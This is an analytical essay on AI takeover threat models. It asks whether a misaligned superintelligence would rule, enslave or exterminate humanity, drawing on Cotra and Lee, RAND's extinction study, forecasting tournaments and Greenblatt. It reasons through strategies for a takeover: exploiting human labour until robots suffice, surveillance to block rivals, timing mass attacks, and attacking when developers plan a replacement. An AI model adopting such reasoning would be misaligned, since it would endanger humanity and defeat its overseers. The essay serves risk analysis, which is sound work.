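| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Hours to make 30 of each alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania does. But Freedonia could make 22.5 buns in the 6 hours it takes to make 10 hot dogs, while Sylvania gives up only 15 buns to make the same number. Opportunity cost is what a resource would have produced in its best other use, so hot dogs have a lower opportunity cost in Sylvania.

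Suppose Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 Sylvanian hot dogs. Freedonia spends 8 hours making the buns instead of 9 making the hot dogs itself, so it saves one hour. Sylvania spends 15 hours making the extra hot dogs instead of 20 making the buns itself, so it saves five.

Suppose a superintelligence takes over Freedonia's kitchens and makes them a thousand times faster at both. The opportunity costs stay the same, so the swap still saves Sylvania five hours. This is the best version of the optimists' argument. A much more productive neighbour would not make people poorer if they kept their own farms and workshops, and they would still gain from any trade it made with them.

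But Freedonia would now save only 3.6 seconds. If arranging the swap and checking the hot dogs took longer than that, Freedonia would do better to make its own. It might also be much more interested in Sylvania's land.

### What the argument takes for granted

Yudkowsky's main objection is that the arithmetic assumes everyone's labour will continue to exist. The arithmetic shows that both countries do better by trading than by not trading, but it doesn't compare trade with conquest. If Freedonia could easily seize Sylvania's fields, it might gain far more by doing so than by trading hot dogs.

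He gives the example of Native Americans, whose labour wasn't necessarily worth more to Europeans than the land they lived on. Colonists traded with them on a large scale, mostly for furs and deerskins, and Massachusetts for a time accepted their shell beads as legal money. The trade didn't stop colonists from taking the land once they were strong enough.

A conqueror could also take both the land and the labour. If Freedonia annexed Sylvania and forced its people to work, it would still have them make hot dogs, because that is where their opportunity cost is lowest, and it would decide how much they got to eat. So even if people kept a comparative advantage in something forever, an AI that could overpower them might use that advantage to decide which jobs to force them to do.

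The example also assumes a fixed number of workers. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because typing would take time away from her clients. If she could make a copy of herself for less than his wages, she would have the copy do the typing. An AI can copy itself on to any suitable computer, so its time is scarce only while chips and electricity are scarce.

The economist Noah Smith has argued that this scarcity could preserve human jobs, since limited computing power would be best used for the most valuable tasks, with the rest left to people. He accepts that the argument could fail if people had to compete with AIs for energy and land. They probably would have to if an indifferent AI were in charge, because growing food takes land and sunlight that the AI could use for solar panels.

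Yudkowsky compares Earth's share of the Sun's light to $77 out of the $170 billion fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault. Arnault would pay $77 for a cookie only if he wanted it that much and couldn't get one for less. Similarly, people could trade for their sunlight only if they used it to make something the AI valued more than anything it could make with the same light. Yudkowsky thinks this would be odd. It would be for an AI with its own advanced industry, but not for one that seized power today with only a few thousand clumsy robots.

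### What happened to the horses

The number of working horses in Britain peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and had fallen below two million by 1924, as engines took over their work. The economic historian Gregory Clark, who gives these figures in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), points out that all the horses could have kept their jobs at a low enough wage, but that this wage wouldn't have paid for their feed, let alone for raising new horses to replace them.

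The number of horses in the United States fell from about 20 million in 1912 to about 4.5 million in 1959.

Some critics reply that horses are a poor test of comparative advantage, which is a theory about voluntary trade, because horses owned nothing and couldn't refuse to work. This is fair, but it makes horses a better comparison for people enslaved by an AI, since their owner would also decide whether they were worth feeding.

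Owners didn't have to kill their horses to reduce the number so sharply, because they could stop breeding them. An AI that was in no hurry could likewise reduce the human population by preventing births. The number of American horses has since recovered to more than six million, largely because people enjoy riding, but an indifferent AI would have no such fondness for people.

### When a forced worker is worth keeping

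An AI that had enslaved someone could compare what she produced with what it would gain by using her resources differently. Let *Q* be what she produces in a year, *K* what it takes to supply and guard her, and *M* what machines would make from the same land and energy, after their own running costs. She is worth keeping if

*Q* > *K* + *M*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that she produces 10 units and that supplying and guarding her uses 4.

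| What machines would make (*M*) | AI's gain from keeping her |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 0 |
| 50 | −44 |

She works equally hard and produces more than she consumes in all three cases, but in the last case the AI still loses 44 units by keeping her.

*M* would probably start low. An AI with few robots and plenty of empty desert for solar panels would lose almost nothing by leaving a farm alone. As its machines improved and the empty land filled up, the farm would become more valuable to it.

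A rough estimate shows how high *M* could go. The world has about 1,900 square metres of cropland per person. A solar farm yields about 10 watts per square metre, averaged over day, night and the seasons, so that much land could supply about 19 kilowatts. If a humanoid robot uses half a kilowatt, the land could power nearly 40 robots continuously. The AI would also need materials and factories to build the robots.

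The AI could keep people using far less land if it made their food in factories. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts. If a factory could turn a tenth of its electricity into food energy, feeding one person would take a kilowatt, as much as two robots use. But two robots working day and night at 40% of human speed would do about twice as much as a person working ten hours a day.

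This comparison only matters for jobs that robots can do. If no robot could repair a particular chip-making machine, 40 robots could not replace the engineer who repairs it.

### Keeping people until the robots are ready

Geoffrey Hinton described this kind of temporary usefulness at a conference in May 2023, shortly after he left Google to speak about the dangers of AI. He said that AI "may keep us around for a while to keep the power stations running," but maybe not after that (Brown, *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, 2023).

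*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes how this period might go. In one of its two endings, the United States and China race to build more powerful AI. By mid-2028, a misaligned superintelligence is advising the American government and running special economic zones, where it builds factories with little regulation. People who have lost their jobs to AI move there for huge salaries. The AI directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses, explaining every detail of the construction work. By the end of the year, the zones are making a million robots a month.

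In *AI 2027*, a joint successor replaces two rival misaligned AIs, one American and one Chinese, in 2029 and serves the interests of both. People realise they are obsolete. A few industries still sell to the robot economy, managers go on pretending to manage, and everyone else lives on a luxurious basic income. In mid-2030, the AI runs out of other places to expand and kills almost everyone with biological weapons, then sends drones after the survivors. In a shorter summary of the scenario, the AI kills everyone once it has enough robots.

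In this scenario, the AI depends on human labour for at least a year but enslaves nobody. It doesn't need force, because people want the jobs and governments want the factories. Threats would only have warned people while they could still switch it off. The AI might have turned to force if people had refused to build the robots, but it is persuasive enough to get their cooperation.

The scenario is a set of guesses, and it compares making them to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. One of the boldest is that a robot economy could double in about a year at first. In support, the scenario notes that a modern car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. But a car factory doesn't make its own presses, computer chips or roof, so it is a long way from copying itself.

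### How much AI depends on people in 2026

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, proposed a test of whether AI systems depend on human workers. She calls them self-sufficient if they could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely after the sudden death of every human.

Today's AI systems are far from being able to operate without human workers. To keep running, they would have to maintain the power grid, the data centres and the chips inside them. To grow for long, they would also have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations.

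Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), discuss how hard it would be to automate all of this. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robots and self-driving cars for years, thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, it might take everyone else decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong, and much of this knowledge isn't in any book.

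Cotra answers that companies would profit from training AIs to do these jobs, and that an intelligent enough AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Lee isn't sure the profits would be large, because he expects chip factories have already automated most of their routine work and need people mainly when something breaks. But AI companies want more chips than manufacturers can make, so anything that helped build new factories faster would be worth a great deal.

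Less glamorous jobs may be just as hard to automate. Lee mentions miners, loggers, and people who climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect fibre-optic cables. If a robot can do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, a person still has to be there to do the other 1%.

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, and she would like someone to count them properly. If the number is 30 million, and each of them relies on ten other people for food, healthcare and schooling, the total is 330 million, or about 4% of humanity. In that case, an AI that wanted only to keep itself running would not need the other 96%.

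### What robots can do

About five million industrial robots were operating in factories in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). That is more than twice as many as seven years earlier, but the world still has more than 600 workers for every robot. Companies installed just over 600,000 robots in 2025, and the federation expects annual installations to grow about 8% a year, to 806,000 in 2029.

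Humanoid robots could matter more, because they might use tools and buildings designed for people. Manufacturers shipped more than 13,000 in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* counts more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year earlier. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) puts the figure at about 19,100.

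The two counts differ more on how the robots are used. TechNode reports that over 70% went to industrial and commercial uses. Counterpoint Research found that more than 60% went to entertainment, research and producing training data, while only 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses. The categories may explain part of the gap, since a robot that entertains shoppers in a shopping centre could count as commercial. By Counterpoint's figures, only about 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses in those six months.

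Humanoid robots are also still much worse than people at most physical work. The Chinese manufacturer UBTech says its Walker S2 is 30% to 50% as productive as a human worker, and it hopes to reach 80% by 2027 (Jacobs, *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*, 2026). The robot's jobs include stacking boxes and moving parts, and a person has to change its hands between tasks. Soft materials are especially difficult. A robot trying to separate two pieces of fabric can distort them if it grips too hard, or fail to pick them up if it grips too gently (People's Daily, *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor*, 2026).

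Progress in unfamiliar places has been faster. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that robots made by the American company Figure completed 56% of their attempts at chores such as folding towels and making beds in 30 homes they hadn't seen before. A version trained without the company's data on human behaviour completed 9%. These are Figure's own results, and a robot that fails 44% of its attempts at household chores is too unreliable to run a power station. But the gap between the two versions suggests that better training can improve robots a great deal.

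At the current pace, manufacturers wouldn't be making a million robots a month by 2028, as they do in *AI 2027*. That rate is 12 million a year, about 240 times the 50,000 humanoids that Counterpoint expects manufacturers to ship in 2026. Production would have to double about every three months to reach it by the end of 2028. If production quadrupled every year, as it nearly did in the first half of 2026, it would reach 12 million in 2030. Industry forecasts are much lower. TechNode reports a projection of 500,000 a year by 2030, and Fortune quotes one of more than a million by the early 2030s. None of these forecasts assumes that a superintelligence is running the factories.

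### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks AI systems will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years, and might be within five. Lee gives this less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance of never happening, with a median estimate of 50 years.

Cotra and Lee disagree partly about why humanoid robots aren't more useful already. Cotra suspects that the robots are limited more by their AI than by their bodies, in which case better AI could quickly make thousands of existing robots more useful. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too. Human hands are full of touch sensors and heal when cut. A human body can work for decades, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week would be too expensive to use.

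He has also seen promising machines spread slowly. Six years ago, he watched small delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since, but most places still don't have them. This is good evidence about how human companies adopt robots, but weaker evidence about how a superintelligence would use them, since it could design and repair them much better than people can.

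Lee and Cotra agree that an AI could run a society of human workers long before it could do without them. People would wear cameras and earpieces, and the AI would tell them exactly what to do. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can replace people cost-effectively, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. An AI in this position would have the strongest reason to enslave people, because it would still need their physical labor but no longer their expertise, and simple work is the easiest kind to force people to do.

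People who work for an AI might be training their own replacements. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in 2026 about gloves that record the position of the wearer's hands and what they touch. He imagined a rogue AI paying people to wear the gloves while doing physical tasks for it. The recordings would give the AI the data it needed to learn to do those tasks itself.

### Signs that the dependence is ending

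Cotra would watch how good robot hands are, how many humanoids companies build, and how much of chip and power production is automated. Lee would also watch how much the robots cost and how easy they are to repair. He expects companies to prefer specialised machines that do 95% to 99% of a job and leave the rest to a person. If robotics advanced quickly but companies still built few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people were still essential.

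The International Federation of Robotics similarly says in *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* that humanoids will have to match existing factory machines on speed, energy use and maintenance costs. Shipments alone are therefore a poor measure of how much work robots do, because a company can ship thousands that are mostly used for dance shows or are out of service awaiting repairs.

A chip factory or power station that ran for a year with nobody inside and repaired its own breakdowns would be much stronger evidence that an AI could do without human workers. So would robots that could build and repair other robots from raw materials. The clearest sign would be a fall in the number of people whose work keeps AI running while the number of AI systems grew.

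These signs might not appear if an AI found another way to become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks a superintelligence might direct people in a laboratory to create tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks this might take decades of new science. If it worked sooner, it would not show up in robot statistics.

### Whether dependence restrains an AI or only delays it

Cotra points out that an AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself. This gives a patient AI with long-term goals a strong reason to wait. It wouldn't stop an AI that didn't think ahead or wrongly believed its robots could replace human workers.

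An AI might also be able to do without human workers sooner than Cotra's test suggests. If everyone died, they would leave behind millions of chips, solar panels and machines. An AI with a few capable robots might run on these for years while it built something better. Sceptics reply that the power grid would fail within weeks, but an AI could prepare by setting up its own solar panels and batteries and stockpiling spare parts. It would then have until its last chips wore out to build a chip factory.

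An AI's dependence on human workers is an even weaker barrier to takeover. Cotra thinks an AI could control the world while still relying on humans for important physical work. People would have some bargaining power if they could organise a strike, but they would need to realise what was happening while the AI still needed their work. The AI in *AI 2027* gives people no reason to strike until it no longer needs them.

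Governments could try to keep AI deliberately dependent on people, for example by requiring chip factories and power stations to use human operators for certain tasks. But companies would save money by automating those tasks, and countries that allowed it might get ahead. Cotra doubts that regulation or other obstacles would delay automation within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AIs were capable of it. That delay could still be valuable if people used it to find out whether their AI systems were misaligned.

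The number of people an AI needs also affects how easily it could control them. Holding tens of millions of workers on every continent would be very hard. Cotra notes that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced or willing people could be enough for an AI to take over. Lee doubts that so few would be enough, because the jobs that still need people are scattered around the world. If Cotra is right, the AI could more easily enslave the workers it needed just as most other people were no longer protected by being useful to it.

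## Whether killing everyone is easier than ruling them

An AI with its own robots and factories wouldn't need human workers, but people might still cause it trouble. It could kill them or control them, and the usual reason given for expecting it to kill them is that killing is easier. Nate Soares makes a version of this argument in a footnote to *But why would the AI kill us?*, where he asks, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" He says taking people apart for materials sounds much easier than building a monitoring system that could detect and stop every human attempt to build a rival superintelligence, even as people tried to evade it.

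In the footnote, he compares killing people only with stopping them from building another superintelligence. That is a much smaller job than running a slave economy, since the AI doesn't want people to work or pay taxes. If killing people is easier than enforcing that one ban, it is also easier than enslaving them, because enslavement would require the AI to enforce the ban and make people work. Even if killing is harder than enforcing the ban, enslavement could be harder still.

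### What "easier" could mean

Killing everyone could be easier than ruling them because it uses fewer resources, is less likely to fail, or could be done by a less capable AI. An option can be easier in one of these ways and harder in another. For example, a town might spend less on killing its stray dogs than on fencing and feeding them for years, but catching the last few could take more skill than building the fence.

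Ruling people has often taken much less capability than killing them all would have. Around 1900, about a thousand senior British officials governed nearly 300 million people in India, with an army made up mostly of Indians. Britain couldn't have killed 300 million people, but it could rule them because many cooperated and most of the others saw no good way to resist. British rule still ended in 1947, so a power that can rule a population can't necessarily rule it forever.

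### One large risk or many small ones

An AI that tried to exterminate people would take one large risk, while an AI that ruled them would take a smaller risk every year. Let *p* be the chance of a successful revolt in any one year. If *p* never changes and each year is independent of the others, the chance that the AI's rule lasts *n* years is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.1%, the AI has a 99.9% chance of staying in power through any given year, but only about a 37% chance of ruling for 1,000 years. It would more likely than not lose power within 700 years. This would matter a great deal to an AI that planned to spend billions of years settling other galaxies.

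Suppose an attempt to kill everyone had a 5% chance of failing. The table shows how long the AI could rule people before its total risk of losing power also reached 5%.

| Yearly chance of a successful revolt | Chance that rule lasts 1,000 years | Years until the total risk reaches 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 51 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 5,100 |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9999% | 51 million |

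If the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000, killing people is the safer choice for any AI that wants to keep power for more than about 51 years. That threshold rises to about 51 million years if the yearly risk is one in a billion.

But the yearly risk would probably fall over time. The AI could keep improving its weapons and surveillance, while people who weren't allowed to make advanced chips would gradually forget how. If the risk started at 0.1% and halved every century, the AI would have about an 87% chance of never losing power to a revolt. If it halved every ten years, the total risk of ever losing power that way would be about 1.5%, well below the 5% risk of a failed extermination. So the argument that a ruler must eventually lose holds only if people remain a lasting threat.

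A similar point applies to resources. Suppose an AI has 10,000 units of resources a year when it takes over, killing everyone would use 1,000 units, and guarding people would use 1 unit a year. Guarding would use more in total after 1,000 years, but killing would take a tenth of the AI's resources in the first year, when it most wanted to build factories. Guarding would take a ten-thousandth of that year's resources, and a ten-millionth of each year's resources once the AI's industry had grown a thousandfold.

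Extermination might not be a single event either. After the main attack, the AI would have to keep searching for survivors until it was satisfied that nobody was left. Finding every person on Earth even once would take much of the same equipment as watching them. An AI that could find the last family hiding in a forest could probably also detect people building a data centre.

A failed extermination would also be much worse for the AI than a revolt against its rule, since a ruler can put down many revolts and stay in power. An AI that killed a third of humanity and then ran into difficulties would face more than five billion people who knew what it intended. A government that ordered every data centre to close today would meet fierce opposition from companies and their customers, but hardly anyone would object after such an attack. Governments that had been enemies would also have a strong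 reason to cooperate.

### What it would take to watch everyone

In 1989, East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff, or one for every 180 people, and a large network of informants. The state collapsed that year anyway. When a crowd gathered at the Berlin Wall, the border guards opened the gates instead of shooting.

Human rulers have to pay guards to watch the population, and the guards may come to sympathise with the people they watch. An AI could use copies of itself, which would have no relatives among those people. It would still have to make sure that the copies kept its goals, but it would also have to do that when using copies to run its factories.

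One commenter on Soares's post argued that several superintelligent police officers for every person would use little energy compared with people's bodies. The officers could also run people's homes and life support. The commenter thought all this would take far less than a trillionth of the AI's eventual resources.

A rough calculation suggests that a very advanced AI could power three police officers for every person, but an early one couldn't. Suppose each officer used a kilowatt, about as much as one of today's most powerful AI chips and ten times as much as a human body. Policing 8.3 billion people would then take about 25 terawatts, which is more than humanity now uses for everything. An AI that had captured only today's power stations couldn't supply that much. An AI that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would need less than a tenth of a trillionth of the Sun's output.

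An early AI wouldn't need to watch everyone so closely. With today's methods, building a rival AI takes so many chips and so much electricity that the early AI could watch chip factories and large electricity users and ignore almost everybody else.

Soares's footnote is more convincing if people could build a superintelligence with much less equipment. If better methods made a few hundred old chips enough, a group could hide them in a basement, and the AI might have to search millions of basements. People would still have to discover those methods while the AI controlled the research laboratories. But an AI that had just taken power might not know how little equipment people needed, and might kill them because it was unsure.

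### How difficult extinction would be

People live in deserts, on remote islands and in the Arctic, and they respond to danger once they notice it. According to *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a catastrophe would cause extinction only if it killed virtually everyone across all these environments and left any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. People would also have to fail to learn about the threat and respond in time.

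In May 2025 RAND, an American research organisation best known for its work on nuclear strategy during the Cold War, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it.

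RAND examined whether AI could wipe out humanity through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate heating of the planet. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes its conclusion on each.

| Threat | Could it cause extinction? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | They found no plausible way | People are too numerous and too widely spread |
| Engineered disease | They couldn't rule it out | Some communities would isolate themselves |
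| Deliberate heating | Yes, but they were unsure what part AI would play | Someone would have to hide a huge industrial effort |

Vermeer thinks some people would survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. To cause extinction, an AI would have to reach communities that had cut themselves off.

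Heating the planet came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Vermeer expects people could survive ordinary climate change, if necessary by moving to the poles. But some gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it met four conditions. It would have to make extinction its objective, gain control of important physical systems such as weapons or chemical plants, and persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing. It would also have to keep running after the people who maintained it were dead, to go on attacking isolated survivors. Today's systems are far from able to run without human maintenance.

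Considering the threats separately may make extinction seem harder than it is. The Sociable also quotes the RAND team's warning that an attacker could combine several methods, and that a population large enough to recover could still die out in the next natural disaster. A few thousand survivors who had lost their farms and medicines would be much easier to wipe out than the same number of people living as they do now.

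### Taking power before killing anyone

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of such dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that a superintelligence wouldn't have to limit itself to the three methods RAND had thought of. This is true, but it doesn't help much in estimating the risk, because nobody can say how well an unknown method would work.

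A better objection is that conquerors rarely kill all their opponents. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. The group calculates that Germany won control with about one death for every 8,000 inhabitants. This leaves out the soldiers killed in the days of fighting before the bombing, but counting them would raise the ratio to only a few deaths per 10,000. Once an AI had control, it could kill everyone by any means and at any pace it chose.

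One commenter replied that RAND had deliberately studied only whether the methods could cause extinction, and that taking power wouldn't make it easier to kill everyone with nuclear weapons. The point about nuclear weapons is fair, but an AI in control would no longer need to hide a programme to heat the planet. It could also spend decades searching for isolated communities, and people could do little to stop it.

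The Observatory wanted to show that extinction was possible, but its argument also suggests that ruling people is easier than killing them all, at least at first. If an AI had to control people before it could exterminate them, it would already largely be ruling them by the time it could choose. It would then need some other reason to kill them, such as wanting their land or expecting a revolt in the distant future.

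### What forecasters expected in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had separate questions about catastrophe and extinction, so its results give some idea of how much harder forecasters thought it would be to kill everyone than to cause a catastrophe. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks worked in teams, wrote out their reasons, and could win money for accuracy and for persuading others. The tournament ended about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its forecasts are now mainly of historical interest.

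Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, gives the median answers. "Catastrophe" meant that AI killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. "Extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left, so some people could still be alive.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts: catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts: extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
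| Superforecasters: catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters: extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

For 2100, the experts thought an AI catastrophe was four times as likely as extinction, and the superforecasters thought it was nearly six times as likely. Both groups apparently expected most AI catastrophes to leave many survivors. For 2030, the ratios were much higher, at about 17 to 1 for the experts and 100 to 1 for the superforecasters. Perhaps both groups expected later AIs to be more capable of killing everyone, but the 2030 figures are so small that their ratios may not mean much.

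The teams that doubted extinction argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult to organise and that people would defend themselves. They added that millions of people live in very remote places, where an AI would have little reason to go to the trouble of killing them. Others replied that an AI might invent new methods as it improved itself, and that it might need to succeed only once.

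The superforecasters were more worried when they assumed that AI would become very capable. During the tournament, the 78 who later answered a follow-up survey gave a median 0.225% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. In the survey, assuming that AI systems would be able to replace human labour cheaply by 2070, they gave a median chance of extinction from any cause of 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200.

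It is hard to know how much weight to give these forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reported that few participants changed their minds during the tournament, even though they could earn money by persuading one another. A commenter there cited a survey of the public in which estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million when the question asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the change in format would have affected the tournament's participants less, since they had more experience with the subject or with probabilities, but nobody had tested it on them.

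The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 short-term questions whose answers could be checked by mid-2025, and found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. The results so far therefore give no good reason to trust the superforecasters' 0.38% over the experts' 3%, or the other way round. Accuracy on questions about the next three years may also be weak evidence of accuracy about the year 2100.

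The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together people who were sceptical of AI risk and people who were worried about it. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the two groups' forecasts were closer when they considered a wider range of harms over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing. Like the tournament's forecasts, these do not settle whether an AI that could kill everyone would find it easier to rule them.

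### What would happen to the survivors

One participant in the tournament wrote that perhaps the most common argument against extinction was that "killing all but 5,000 humans is incredibly difficult." AISafety.info, a website written by specialists and volunteers, responds to this argument in *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* It accepts that many people would survive a nuclear war, and that an AI might not bother to hunt down remote groups who posed no threat. But it argues that those groups would still have to live on a planet the AI was turning into an industrial site.

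An AI's industry could keep growing until it ran short of matter and energy in the solar system, whereas an explosion destroys only a limited area and people can become immune to a disease. The industry's waste heat alone could kill a herder in the Sahara too far away for any attack to reach.

This is a good answer to the claim that some people would always survive, but it applies only if the AI keeps control, keeps expanding and doesn't care about people. AISafety.info acknowledges that an AI might spare people if it cared about them a little or had made a deal with them. The survivors might also live for years or decades before the factories reached them, which would give them time to resist if they had the means.

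An AI that attacked people would have to find them, but one that kept building could kill them without knowing where they were. To keep them alive, it would have to build shelters or slow its expansion. Both ruling people and deliberately exterminating them would then take more effort than letting them die as a side effect of construction.

Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that extinction wasn't plausible in their scenarios unless someone intended it. That seems right while humans still govern, because people would notice a huge industrial effort to heat the planet and try to stop it. But the conclusion may not hold for an AI that has already taken power, which could heat the planet as a side effect of its industry.

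### Whether killing would help an AI win power

A stronger AI could kill people more easily but would have less reason to fear them. A weak AI might fail to kill enough people to make itself safe, and it would probably need human workers.

| The AI's position | Reason to kill people for safety | Ability to kill everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly ahead of humanity | Strong, because people could still defeat it | Low |
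| In power, but not yet secure | Fairly strong, because people might win back control | Growing |
| Far ahead of humanity | Very weak, because people could hardly inconvenience it | High |

An AI may be most dangerous when it has won only part of the power it wants. In his notes for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt says such an AI might kill most people to keep the power it had. One critic of his argument thinks an AI would find extermination attractive as soon as it had enough robots to manage without people, because its later plans would be much simpler with nobody left to interfere.

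How long an AI would stay in that position depends on how quickly it improved. If it went from slightly ahead to far ahead in a month, it might do better to wait than to risk an attack. If this took 20 years, it would have to choose between killing people and living with the danger for that long.

Greenblatt suspects that waiting would often be wiser. A mass killing would make the outcome less predictable and could provoke a stronger response, while an AI that gained power slowly might never provoke one. He points to *AI 2027*, in which the AI kills almost everyone only at the end, when their deaths make almost no difference to its hold on power. Any earlier attack would have put its plans at risk.

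Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of taking control if it builds up power quietly, and a 70% chance if it launches a sudden mass attack. It will choose to build up power quietly. But if its developers plan to replace it next week, the quiet approach may have only a 20% chance of success, and the AI will do better to attack. A weak AI under pressure could therefore kill a great many people even if it would have preferred to wait.

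Greenblatt also asks how much an AI would gain from each further death. Killing the people who could repair a power grid or command an army might greatly improve its chances of taking power. Killing nine-tenths of humanity instead of three-tenths might add very little, and could even lower the chances of an AI that still wanted human allies. If there were many rogue AIs in different situations, however, at least one would be more likely to benefit from causing mass deaths, for example by starting a pandemic. He adds that failed attempts to take power could kill many people before any AI succeeded.

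### The comparison with coups

Military coups are often nearly bloodless. In Lisbon in April 1974, army officers overthrew Portugal's dictatorship in a day, and only a handful of people died. Some of the troops sent to stop them refused to fire. If the officers had begun by shelling the city, those troops would have had a good reason to fight.

Greenblatt thinks that coup leaders often do best by avoiding bloodshed, and that the same would be true of an AI. His critics answer that coup leaders want a population to rule, while an AI would get nothing from having subjects. He replies that some human rulers don't need many subjects either, because most of their countries' wealth comes from minerals.

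Coup leaders have two reasons to avoid killing people. They want people to govern afterwards, and killing could provoke resistance during the coup. An AI with enough robots would lack the first reason, but it would still have the second for as long as people could decide whether to fight back. The comparison therefore suggests that an AI might take power without killing many people, but it gives no reason to expect the AI to spare them once they can no longer resist.

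### What would settle the question

The most useful measurement would be a yearly estimate of how few chips people need to train an AI of a given ability. If the number stayed in the tens of thousands, an AI could stop people from building a rival by watching a few hundred sites. If it fell to the number found in an ordinary office, Soares's claim about monitoring would be much stronger.

Researchers could also test how well AI systems catch people trying to hide something. One team could try to train a small forbidden model on hidden computers while an AI monitor looked for it in records of electricity use, purchases and messages. If clever teams kept escaping detection even as the monitors improved, an AI would have more reason to fear the people it ruled. If the monitors soon caught nearly everyone, the yearly risk of a revolt might be closer to one in a billion than one in a thousand.

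RAND or another group could repeat the study, this time assuming that an AI had already taken power and no longer needed human workers. The team would need to estimate how much of the planet the AI could use before the last isolated groups died, and how much growth it would lose by leaving them a habitable region. This would show whether people could survive without the AI's help, which the original study couldn't do because it began with humans still in charge.

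Researchers could test the argument about power in simulations where AI agents compete with weaker groups and choose whether to attack, govern or ignore them. They could then vary how much stronger the agents were. If the agents attacked most often when they were strong enough to win but still had something to fear, that would support the idea that the middle position is the most dangerous. Agents that know they are playing a game may not act as they would with real power, so the result would be more convincing if they made the same choices in tasks they believed were real.

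## Whether extinction or enslavement could be undone

People who fear extinction more than enslavement often say that nobody could recover from extinction, whereas people under a tyrant may one day get free. They are almost certainly right about extinction. But their hope of escaping tyranny comes from the history of human rulers, who grew old and needed other people to carry out their orders. A superintelligence with its own robots would not age or need people to carry out its orders.

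### If some people survived

If 99% of people died, the 83 million or so survivors could have children and rebuild, but extinction would be permanent. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the step from 99% to 100% was far bigger than the step from peace to 99%, although most people think the first step is bigger. His reason was that Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago.

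Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, writes that people might well rebuild even after a complete collapse of civilisation. Anyone who predicts a permanent collapse therefore has to explain what would prevent a recovery.

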